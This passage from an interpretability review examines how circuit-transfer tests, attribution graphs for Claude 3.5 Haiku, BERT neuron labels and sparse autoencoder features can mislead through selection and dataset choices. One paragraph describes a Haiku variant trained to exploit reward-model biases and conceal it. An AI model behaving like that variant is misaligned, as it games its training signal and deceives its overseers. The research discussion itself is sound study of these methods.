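These results depend on what researchers leave intact when they test a circuit. Suppose an attention head has edges to 40 later components, and the search kept two of them in the circuit. In edge-level evaluation, only those two edges carry the original signal, and the other 38 carry activations from a corrupted prompt. In source-level evaluation, all 40 carry the original signal because at least one of the head's edges is in the circuit.

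Source-level evaluation can make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect. In the largest Pythia model, the core shared by all five conditions had an accuracy of 0.12 at edge level and about 0.97 at source level. A circuit might therefore seem to transfer to new prompts only because the test restored its missing edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested transfer at edge level, which makes their positive results more convincing.

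### Checking that the tests can find a difference

A failure to find specialised circuits means little if the method could not have found them. To test whether their method could, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules, with a cue at the start of the prompt showing which one applied. Under the first rule, the model had to copy an answer from earlier in the prompt. Under the second, it had to give an answer memorised in training for the word it was asked about and ignore the rest of the prompt.

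Seven of ten networks learned both rules. In six of these, the researchers confirmed with separate ablations that the rules depended on different parts of the network. Removing the later layers' attention heads damaged copying but not recall, while removing those layers' MLPs damaged recall but not copying. The researchers then ran their usual search and transfer tests on these six networks.

This time the circuits clearly differed between rules. Circuits from repeated runs on the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with an average transfer efficiency of −0.06. The method can therefore detect a large difference, such as one between attention heads and MLPs, but it might not distinguish two mechanisms in a pretrained model that share most of their components.

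The researchers also repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement. Circuits from different frequency bands again transferred well, with efficiencies of 0.94 to 0.99. Rare words no longer had consistently larger circuits, which suggests that this difference was specific to copying.

The study has several limits, most of which Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge. It covers one family of models, two tasks and mainly one kind of variation. The copying test could miss an advantage of less than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The circuits do not distinguish between token positions, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions without the tests detecting it. The tests also could not detect different computations inside a single head or MLP.

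In the copying task, edges also kept a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on their own band. This advantage largely disappeared when the researchers set removed activations to zero, but that ablation damaged the larger models so badly that little was left to compare. When they used average activations instead, the advantage was not statistically significant, although transfer efficiency in the largest model fell to 0.66. Weak specialisation is therefore still possible.

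### How far the results conflict

Where the studies cover similar ground, they mostly agree. The copying task resembles the sequence task that Rai and colleagues used, and all nine of their sequence pairs transferred both ways. On subject-verb agreement, Wu and colleagues found that a 160-million-parameter Pythia model used different edges for different templates. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one template with the same model and found that circuits for rare and common nouns overlapped about as much as circuits found repeatedly for the same nouns. These findings are compatible, since a model could easily use one mechanism for "The book on the table" and "The tome on the table" but a different one when the subject comes last.

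Part of the remaining disagreement comes from how the researchers measure transfer. Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested a change of layout, removing the ten unrelated words from the copying prompts. They compared each circuit's accuracy on the other layout with its accuracy on the layout it was found on, and reported a transfer efficiency of 96.7% in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. For example, the circuit from the short prompts scored 82.7% on short prompts and 80.4% on long ones.

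Rai and colleagues would instead have compared the short-prompt circuit's 80.4% on long prompts with the long-prompt circuit's 92.4%, a shortfall of 12 points. There was no shortfall in the other direction, because the long-prompt circuit outperformed the short-prompt circuit even on short prompts. By this standard, the pair would probably count as one-way transfer, the most common outcome among the 136 pairs.

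The two groups interpret one-way transfer differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it between frequency bands to circuit size, since a larger circuit contains most of the edges in a smaller one. That explanation does not apply directly to the 136 pairs, whose circuits all had the same share of edges. But a fixed share may be more than an easy variant needs and too small for a hard one, so one-way transfer is weak evidence of separate mechanisms there too.

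The more basic disagreement is about what a researcher can infer from edges. Some of the comparisons by Rai and colleagues show why overlap is a poor guide. In this table, "own" is the score of the circuit found on the prompts used for the test:

| Model and prompts | Edge overlap | First circuit on second prompts | Second circuit on first prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: sums in symbols, sums in words | 0.35 | 1.00 (own 0.97) | 0.90 (own 0.93) |
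| Llama: first box, eighth box | 0.45 | 0.52 (own 0.91) | 0.79 (own 0.97) |
| GPT-2 small: names, letters | 0.30 | 0.56 (own 0.83) | 0.60 (own 0.73) |

The arithmetic circuits shared fewer edges than the box circuits did, yet they worked far better on each other's prompts. Across all 136 pairs, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way. Even circuits from two halves of one variant's prompts overlapped by only 0.58. An overlap of about 0.5 is therefore almost no help in judging whether two circuits are interchangeable.

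High faithfulness is no better evidence that a dataset involves only one mechanism, since the mixed circuit for sums and boxes was faithful to both. That circuit would also transfer to either task, just as the whole model would transfer to every task, because each contains everything the prompts require. Successful transfer therefore shows that a circuit contains enough to handle the new prompts, but not that it uses the same parts to handle them or that the mechanism is simple. For example, arithmetic circuits transferred well across phrasings, although other researchers have found that language models add by combining many small heuristics.

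### A test for a new case

Suppose that researchers want to know whether "The book on the table" and "Beside the lamps, the book" engage one agreement circuit or two. They could combine the best parts of these studies:

1. Fix the circuit size, the type of ablation and the largest acceptable shortfall before looking at any results.
2. Find several circuits for each wording, using new prompts each time.
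3. Test every circuit at edge level on unseen prompts of both wordings, and compare its score with those of the circuits found on the wording being tested.
4. Take the edges that are specific to one wording, add them to the edges that both wordings share, and measure the gain on each wording.

Researchers need to repeat the search to see how much circuits differ when the wording stays the same. If each wording's circuit fails on the other wording by much more than that difference, the model probably handles the two wordings differently. If each circuit works on both wordings, researchers can use one circuit for both, even if their lists of edges look very different.

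The last step is most useful when transfer works in only one direction. If edges found only with "Beside the lamps, the book" help just as much with "The book on the table", they are probably general-purpose edges that one search happened to keep. If they help only with their own wording, they probably belong to a separate mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues found ratios of 0.81 to 0.97 for word frequency in the copying task and about zero for two rules known to use different parts, which gives a rough scale. A ratio of 0.5 would suggest that the wordings share some of the mechanism, and researchers could then look for where in the network the routes separate.

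The agreement templates in GPT-2 small would be a good place to start, because the two groups have almost no edges in common and nobody has reported a full set of transfer tests between them. The main obstacle is computing time. Finding the 75 copying circuits took about 736 hours of processor time on models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. For models with a billion parameters or more, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least five searches per condition, rather than the three they ran.

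## Claude 3.5 Haiku cases chosen where the method worked

A search that averages over prompts can merge two mechanisms into one circuit, as it did with sums and box questions. Tracing one prompt at a time avoids this, but the conclusion depends heavily on which prompts the researchers trace and which results they show. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced single prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They presented ten case studies on subjects such as rhyme, medical diagnosis and the refusal of harmful requests. They are unusually open about this selection, estimating that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried and calling the cases they highlight "undoubtedly a biased sample".

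Casper complained that readers could not tell how much *Zoom In* had left out. For the Claude 3.5 Haiku cases, readers have a rough figure for this, and can ask what conclusions they can draw from examples chosen because the method worked on them.

### From a prompt to an attribution graph

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues built their circuits from learned features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, explain how. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. At each layer it reads the residual stream and activates a few features, and each feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

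estimated MLP output at layer n = sum over layers m ≤ n of (weights from m to n) × (feature activations at layer m).

Training penalises both inaccurate estimates and using many features at once. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the output tokens it promotes.

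Substituting these features for the MLPs produces a replacement model that imitates the original imperfectly. To study a prompt, researchers fix the attention patterns at their original values and add error nodes to correct for differences between the estimated and real MLP outputs. The adjusted model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The adjustments guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the explanation is right. A better guide is how much of the output comes through interpretable features and how much comes through error nodes, which can't be interpreted.

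An attribution graph shows how the adjusted model reached its output. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likeliest outputs. The edge from feature s to feature t has the value

activation of s × weight from s to t.

If a feature for Texas has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it contributes 2 to the second feature's input. With attention held fixed, the edges into a feature add up to its total input.

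Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers prune it. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group related features by hand, because the features are often narrower than the concept they want to study. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A group labelled 'say "during"' would contain different features on different prompts, and researchers have to judge which ones belong.

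The finished diagram is a hypothesis about Haiku, drawn from a simplified imitation of the model. Researchers test this hypothesis by changing the activations of features in the original model.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin" with 98% probability. It could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall its capital, or it could have memorised a link between the two cities.

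In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate a group of features for Texas, with some help from the word "state". Features for "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both groups make "Austin" more likely, partly through features specific to that answer. Besides this two-step route through Texas, the graph has a direct edge from Dallas to the Austin features.

To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues set one group of features at a time to minus twice its normal activation. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Haiku named other state capitals, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, it stopped naming a capital. One of the five tests had little effect and left Austin at 91%.

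A more specific test replaced the middle step. The researchers traced the same question about Oakland and found a group of features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. If Haiku really looks up the capital of whatever state it has identified, it should now answer "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentions Dallas. It did, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports similar results for four other places:

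| Features activated in place of Texas | Strength | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

A memorised link from Dallas to Austin cannot explain answers such as "Constantinople". These answers are also better evidence than a drop in accuracy, because many kinds of damage could stop Haiku from saying "Austin", but very few would make it say "Constantinople".

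The test has limits. Places outside the United States needed four times the strength, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places may fit less naturally into this circuit. An activation eight times its usual size may put the model in a state it never reaches on its own. The swaps show that the two-step route can determine the answer, but they don't measure how much of the original 98% came from that route rather than the shortcut.

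### A rhyme prepared before the line begins

The rhyme study examines when Haiku chooses a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, although Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break raised the probability of ending on "habit" from 19% to 95%, and Haiku continued "His hunger was" with "a powerful habit". Inserting features for "green" had an effect only when done at the line break.

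The result surprised the researchers, which is some reassurance that they did not pick features to fit a story they already had. But one couplet cannot show how often Haiku plans its rhymes. The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. This suggests that the model can generally use such features when someone supplies them, but it doesn't show how often the model activates them unaided.

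The researchers found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, either Claude 3.5 Haiku did not plan or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word. The model could therefore have planned in anywhere from about half to all of the poems investigated.

### How the tool shapes the sample

Lindsey and colleagues looked for prompts that were simple enough to keep the errors manageable, and wrote up those whose graphs taught them something. They list six circumstances in which the method tends to fail:

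- the answer depends on a long passage of reasoning, with no single decisive token;
- the prompt is longer than about a hundred tokens;
- the model takes many internal steps, so that errors accumulate;
- the subject is obscure or the wording is disguised, and the transcoder lacks the features it needs;
- the puzzle is why the model did *not* do something, since the graph shows only active features;
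- the answer repeats a word from earlier in the prompt.

The last of these is what induction heads do. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph has an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it, since the method takes the attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues concede that older methods handle this case better. They had the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" back to option B, but not to anything that identified 1945 as correct.

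The method can fail when a prompt's wording is disguised. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. They could see that refusal features were active, but not what had activated them.

The published cases therefore favour short prompts, familiar subjects and computations that take place mainly in the MLPs. This can make a mechanism look much more common than it is. Imagine that a model answers 20% of factual questions in two steps and the other 80% by some route that depends on attention. If the tool gives a readable graph for 75% of the two-step questions and 12.5% of the others, its overall success rate is

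0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25.

In this invented example, 60% of the readable graphs would show two-step reasoning, three times its real share. The example has the same success rate that Lindsey and colleagues report, so we cannot rule out a distortion this large from that rate alone.

The figure of a quarter is best read as a rough success rate for the tool when used by its developers, who chose the prompts and judged which results were "satisfying". It does not mean that they understand a quarter of what Haiku does, and they say that even the successful cases reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

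### Testing after the choice

Lindsey and colleagues say they tried to run their validation experiments only after they had picked a case. They also labelled and grouped the features before they measured the effect of changing them. The order matters because a test that comes after the choice can still fail. For the same reason, brain researchers should not use the same data to choose voxels and to measure their response.

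At least one experiment on Haiku did not give the result the researchers predicted. They asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays and activated its features for unfamiliar names. According to their account of how Haiku recognises people it knows about, this should have made it decline to answer, but it still answered "Basketball". The researchers reported the failure and said that such failures were uncommon in their case studies.

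Researchers still make some choices after seeing the results. Ameisen and colleagues say they typically try an intervention at several layers and use the layer with the largest effect. Researchers can also increase an intervention's strength until it has an effect, and some of the interventions on names went up to 20 times a feature's reference activation. Both practices make it easier to confirm that a group of features matters. They are less of a concern for the capital-city swaps, because strengthening an irrelevant group would be unlikely to produce the right foreign capital.

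Some of the agreement between a graph and an experiment is also automatic. The procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

### What a microscope can establish

Lindsey and colleagues defend their approach by comparing it to a microscope, whose value depends on the discoveries people make with it. They think case studies like theirs are the best way to judge an interpretability method. Olah and Jermyn made a similar point about Robert Hooke's discovery of cells.

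The defence works for claims that something exists. If the swaps show that Haiku used a representation of Texas to answer one question, that remains true however many graphs for other questions are unreadable. Selecting cases raises the chance that a pattern in a graph is an accident, but the later experiments address that risk.

Choosing cases where the method worked does not justify claims about what the model usually does, because these depend on the prompts that the researchers left out. Lindsey and colleagues mostly avoid such claims. In their discussion of limitations, they say that they make claims only about specific examples, and that planning in poems is probably more widespread but they do not mean to claim this. They are less careful in the introduction, where they say that Haiku's computations are highly abstract and generalise across contexts. They also say there that Haiku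 "routinely" uses several internal reasoning steps, although ten successful case studies cannot show how often it does so.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" supports some of its broader claims with evidence from beyond its chosen cases. To test whether Haiku represents ideas independently of language, the paper takes paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations, and counts the features active on both versions of a text, using pairs of unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Features in the middle layers were the least tied to one language, and Haiku shared more of them across languages than a smaller model did.

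They also studied a version of Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to keep quiet about it. A feature representing those biases was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the dialogue format. In both studies the researchers could count activations without understanding a graph, so whether the tool produced a readable graph did not affect which texts they counted. But these results are about features, not circuits, and a feature can be active on every text while having little to do with most of the answers.

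The difference between finding something and measuring how common it is also matters for safety. Lindsey and colleagues warn that if their method found no problem in a model, this would be only modest evidence that the model was safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains some dangerous mechanism, and that the method would detect it a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. If researchers look and find nothing, the chance falls to

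(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.077,

or about 8%. Finding the mechanism, by contrast, would settle the matter.

### Measurements on randomly chosen text

Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement model on text they had not selected for readable graphs. They drew prompts at random from a public dataset and kept those where a small 18-layer model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the most obvious words. The replacement model, with transcoder features in place of every MLP and no error nodes to correct them, chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time.

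The test is hard because an error in an early layer affects every later layer, while the graphs in the case studies include error nodes. But the transcoder for Haiku was less accurate than the one for the small model, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% rather than 11.5%, so the 50% figure may be too favourable a guide to Haiku.

They also checked whether the graphs predict experimental results. For pairs of features, they compared the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph with the effect of ablating the earlier feature in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ordered the effects perfectly. An edge in a graph is therefore a good guide to the effect of an ablation, but far from a certain one.

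A graph is less reliable over long chains of steps than between neighbouring ones. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the adjusted replacement model and in the original, the effects one layer later were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Over further layers the effects diverged, especially in size. A graph is therefore weaker evidence of how an early feature affects the final answer, unless an experiment has tested that effect directly, as the capital-city swaps did.

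### Replications by other groups

Other researchers can now trace circuits. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe an open-source library that needs only a single prompt and works on models with up to 14 billion parameters. They warn of the same two gaps, in attention and in error nodes. Anthropic released the tools along with some graphs that its researchers had not yet analysed, and invited others to study them. Nobody had picked those graphs for being easy to explain, so a report on how many of them made sense would be better evidence about the method than another successful case.

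*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a replication by the interpretability company Goodfire, applied the method to a task that researchers already partly understood. Goodfire's researchers gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which calls for a number above 11. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had earlier traced the model's ability to choose a later year to MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it.

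Goodfire built its graph from that one prompt. It took the 16 most influential features for each of the ten likeliest answers, hand-picked those with a clear or interesting role, and examined them with about 100 starting years. Several were obviously connected with larger numbers and were most active just before the larger values in a series. But not all of them behaved like the neurons in the earlier study. The most influential feature for the answer "18" promoted high numbers, particularly those above 60, with no clear dependence on the starting year, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another feature affected the answer only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714, and Goodfire suspects that similar features cover other ranges.

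These features may well help GPT-2 small with the original prompt. When the war begins in 1711, almost any high number is a good answer, so a feature can be useful without comparing anything. A researcher who looked only at the graph might have concluded that each feature performs a comparison, but testing other starting years showed that some do not. Choosing features from one prompt had favoured those that work for a war beginning in 1711.

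*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by researchers at Stanford University and the AI research organisation Transluce, replicates the Dallas example more closely. It uses a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and ordinary neurons instead of learned features. The researchers wrote 50 questions about state capitals. For the Dallas question, their method identified 257 important neurons, and they chose 23 of these with particularly meaningful descriptions. The 23 fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital.

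The match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers knew the six groups in advance and had 257 neurons to choose from. Their interventions are better evidence. When they increased or suppressed each group's activity, five of the six groups, all but the one for the word "state", changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted their supposed role. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

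They then moved from the single example to all 50 questions, changing the activation of the most influential neuron in the group for naming a capital. On most of the questions, this switched the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". Since the questions name only a city, the model must have been able to work out the state. This fits the two-step account, although the model may have looked up the state only because the intervention made the question seem to ask for it.

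This replication is the most useful for judging how common the mechanism is, because the researchers did not need a readable graph for each question. A researcher could test Haiku the same way by writing a few hundred questions of this form, swapping the state features in each one, and counting how often the answer changes to the capital of the swapped-in state. The result would apply only to questions about state capitals, but it would cover those that the graphs fail to explain.

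To estimate how often the method succeeds, researchers would need to draw prompts at random and decide beforehand what counts as a satisfactory explanation. With 200 prompts and a success rate of 25%, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method works, the overall picture in a graph is usually clear within one or two hours. At that rate, reading 200 graphs would take 200 to 400 hours.

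## A BERT neuron whose apparent meaning changed with the dataset

The researchers who traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled its features partly by reading the texts that activated them. This is a common way to work out what part of a network does, but Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that it can mislead when all the texts come from one source.

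BERT can summarise a sentence as a list of 768 numbers. Bolukbasi and colleagues called each number a neuron and looked for the sentences that gave it the highest values. For neuron 221, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so the neuron seemed to detect song titles. But the top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and reported events such as an air battle in 1940, and those from novels described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

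To find out how common this was, the researchers collected 624,712 sentences from four datasets: the Quora questions, the novels and two different selections from Wikipedia. They gave annotators sets of ten sentences, each set from a single dataset. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a randomly chosen neuron. Others contained the top sentences for a random direction, which is a weighted sum of all 768 numbers with arbitrary weights. The rest contained random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not how the researchers had chosen it.

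| Sentences in the set | Number of sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a random neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns were real in the sense that two people usually agreed on whether there was one. But the patterns changed with the dataset, and the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, produced patterns as often as single neurons did, so seeing a pattern is almost no evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

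In Elgin's terms, the Quora questions can exemplify the property of being about songs, because they have it. A researcher's mistake would be to treat them as representative of everything that strongly activates neuron 221, when they represent at most the Quora questions that do.

### Why the patterns appeared

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three compatible explanations. One is that the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's 768-dimensional space, so the sentences furthest along any direction differ from one dataset to the next. The top sentences from one dataset may also activate a neuron less strongly than those from another. When the researchers compared the top ten activations for the same neuron in two datasets, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time.

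This explains why the patterns differ, but not why patterns appear at all. The second explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the edge of a dataset are often about the same subject. The researchers found that the top sentences were closer to one another in the full embedding space when annotators saw a pattern than when they did not. The third explanation is that people see patterns that are not there. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another reported 1.6.

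A few odd sentences also appeared in the top ten for many neurons. One Quora question about a word in a Dr. Dre song was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of questions filled 48% of top-ten places. This may partly explain why neuron 221 seemed to respond to songs. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed these sentences.

The study also found some meanings that carried over between datasets. It sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common across the groups. For a random ordering of five groups, the chance of this is 2/120, or about 1.7%. In a single dataset, it happened for 23% to 30% of combinations of neuron and word. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9%, which is still far more than the one in 13 million expected by chance if the datasets were independent.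 So some directions in BERT have a consistent relation to certain words, but most relations found in one dataset do not hold in all of the other three.

The obvious remedy is to use several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) checks that the top prompts for each neuron it studies come from at least two parts of a varied collection of text. This would catch a neuron whose examples all came from Quora, but not one with nine examples from Quora and one from elsewhere. A stricter test would be to write the description using one source and try it on another.

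### Three features in two neurons

The same neuron can also seem to mean different things because it contributes to several features. This happens in a distributed representation, where each feature is spread over many neurons. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so not every feature can have its own neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier experiments in which small networks learned to use superposition when each feature was rare in the training data.

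The simplest example has three features and two neurons. Each feature is an arrow of length 1 on a flat plane, and the arrows point 120° apart, as far from one another as possible. The overlap between two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is −1/2. Suppose that the features are songs, dates and pockets, and that the song arrow is 15° from the first neuron's axis. Each feature then activates the two neurons as follows:

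| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Songs | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| Dates | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Pockets | −0.26 | −0.97 |

A later layer can detect songs by measuring how far the activations point along the song arrow. The result is 1 if a text mentions only songs and −1/2 if it mentions only dates or only pockets, so the layer can treat any negative value as "no songs". If a text mentions both songs and dates, the result is 1/2, which is weaker evidence of songs. If it mentions all three, the arrows cancel out and the result is 0, the same as for a text that mentions none. These overlaps seldom matter when features are rare. If each feature appeared independently in 1% of texts, only about 1% of the texts with any of them would have more than one.

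Neuron 2 would behave much like BERT's neuron 221. The texts that activated it most would be about dates in a collection that covered all three subjects, but about songs in a collection with no dates. Looking only at the strongest activations can also give the wrong idea of what the neuron usually does. If songs were ten times as common as dates, they would account for almost four-fifths of the neuron's total positive activation, yet none of the top examples would mention them.

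Neuron 1 looks much clearer because only songs activate it positively. A researcher who wanted a good illustration would naturally pick it, and readers might then conclude that this network gives each feature its own neuron, which is impossible with three features and two neurons. Calling it a "song neuron" also leaves out dates, which push its activation down to −0.71. Ablating it would therefore damage the network's representation of dates as well.

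This example shows that superposition can produce the illusion, but it may not have done so in BERT. The results for random directions suggest that narrow datasets and clusters of similar sentences would be enough. A neuron can also respond to unrelated things without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with one neuron, which either fires or does not, and four equally common features that each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts that feature's token with certainty but must guess among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires for two, the network always guesses between two tokens and the loss falls to ln 2, or 0.69, so training would favour the neuron with two meanings.

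### Sparse autoencoders and random draws

If superposition hides features among the neurons, a researcher might recover them by finding the arrows. This is the aim of a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Gorton used to find missing curve detectors. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on the MLP of a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The autoencoder rewrites the MLP's activations x as

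x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a direction of length 1 in the learned dictionary, and each f is how active that feature is. It calculates each f from x with a layer of weights and sets negative results to zero. Training minimises

(size of the error)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …),

and the second term penalises using many features at once.

In the two-neuron example, a text about songs has activations of 0.97 and 0.26. A dictionary that contains the song arrow can describe them with one feature at strength 1. A dictionary with only the two neurons' axes would need both, at a total strength of 1.23. The penalty therefore pushes the autoencoder towards the arrows, as long as texts usually mention one subject at a time.

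The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely has 4,096 features. If only 5% of them made sense to a person, that would still be about 200, more than enough for an impressive set of examples. They therefore treated their detailed studies of single features only as proof that interpretable features exist. To argue that the typical feature is interpretable, they rated features drawn at random. If only 5% made sense, a random draw of 50 would include two or three on average.

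Choosing features at random prevents researchers from showing only their best ones, but it does not solve the problem seen in BERT. Bolukbasi and colleagues also chose their neurons at random, but they looked at a narrow selection of texts. Bricken and colleagues address this by asking that a feature's description hold on varied texts, including texts written to test it, and fit the feature's effects on later layers.

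### Different dictionaries from different seeds

A random draw also does not show whether another training run would have produced the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, with the same text in the same order. Only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, differed. Each dictionary had 32,768 features.

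Since the order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, the researchers used an algorithm that matches the two dictionaries' features one to one and maximizes the average similarity of the pairs. They ran it twice, once on the weights that detect features and once on the directions that write them back. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. With nine seeds, about 35% of features still appeared in only one dictionary. For Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared 30% of their features.

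Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict quite accurately where the feature was active. Its closest match in the other dictionary responded to single characters inside longer words. On average, features that appeared in more dictionaries were easier to interpret, but someone who found the Supreme Court feature would have had no reason to suspect that it depended on the seed.

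Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a list of the features the model uses. However, dictionaries overlapped more when they were smaller or trained for longer, and an older kind of autoencoder was more stable than the kind that produced the 42% figure.

A larger and more reassuring study of seeds, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), found that the features which reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial details of wording. Sets of unstable features from different seeds could still describe the same part of activation space. For example, one dictionary might cover a plane with arrows at 0° and 90°, while another covers the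 same plane with arrows at 45° and 135°, so the two have no arrow in common.

A researcher who wants to present one feature as an example can retrain the autoencoder a few times and see whether the feature reappears. If it does not, the plane may be the better example. Retraining takes a lot of compute for a dictionary as large as the one behind the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Readable features in networks that learned nothing

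Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the kind of control that the dead salmon study showed was needed. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They drew 100 random features from each autoencoder and had a language model describe each feature from examples. The language model then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature.

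In the largest model, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained network. As a further control, the researchers removed all consistency from the input by replacing each token's representation with fresh noise every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. In the smallest models, the trained networks scored noticeably higher than the random ones.

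As with the probes on randomised copies of BERT, the high scores are not really errors. Random weights still give a word such as "serendipitous" a consistent representation, so a feature can fire on that word and a description of it can be correct. Random weights can also preserve superposition already in the input. When Heap and colleagues compressed three features into two dimensions and passed them through a random network, three separate arms were still visible in the output. The features have the described property, but they cannot exemplify anything the network learned.

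The trained and random networks did differ in how many tokens their features responded to. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas, while in random models features at every depth responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues claim only that a good average score does not prove an autoencoder has found something learned, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. A researcher choosing a feature as an example of what a model has learned should therefore prefer one that a random network would be unlikely to have. A feature for Texas that responds to Dallas, Austin and Houston is a better candidate than one that responds only to the word "Texas".

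### The case for reading neurons directly

By late 2026, some researchers doubted that neurons had been so hard to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata (2026) argues that most neurons in modern networks are understandable without a dictionary. Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and the studies of curve detectors, now thinks that *Zoom In* misread its most influential evidence for superposition.

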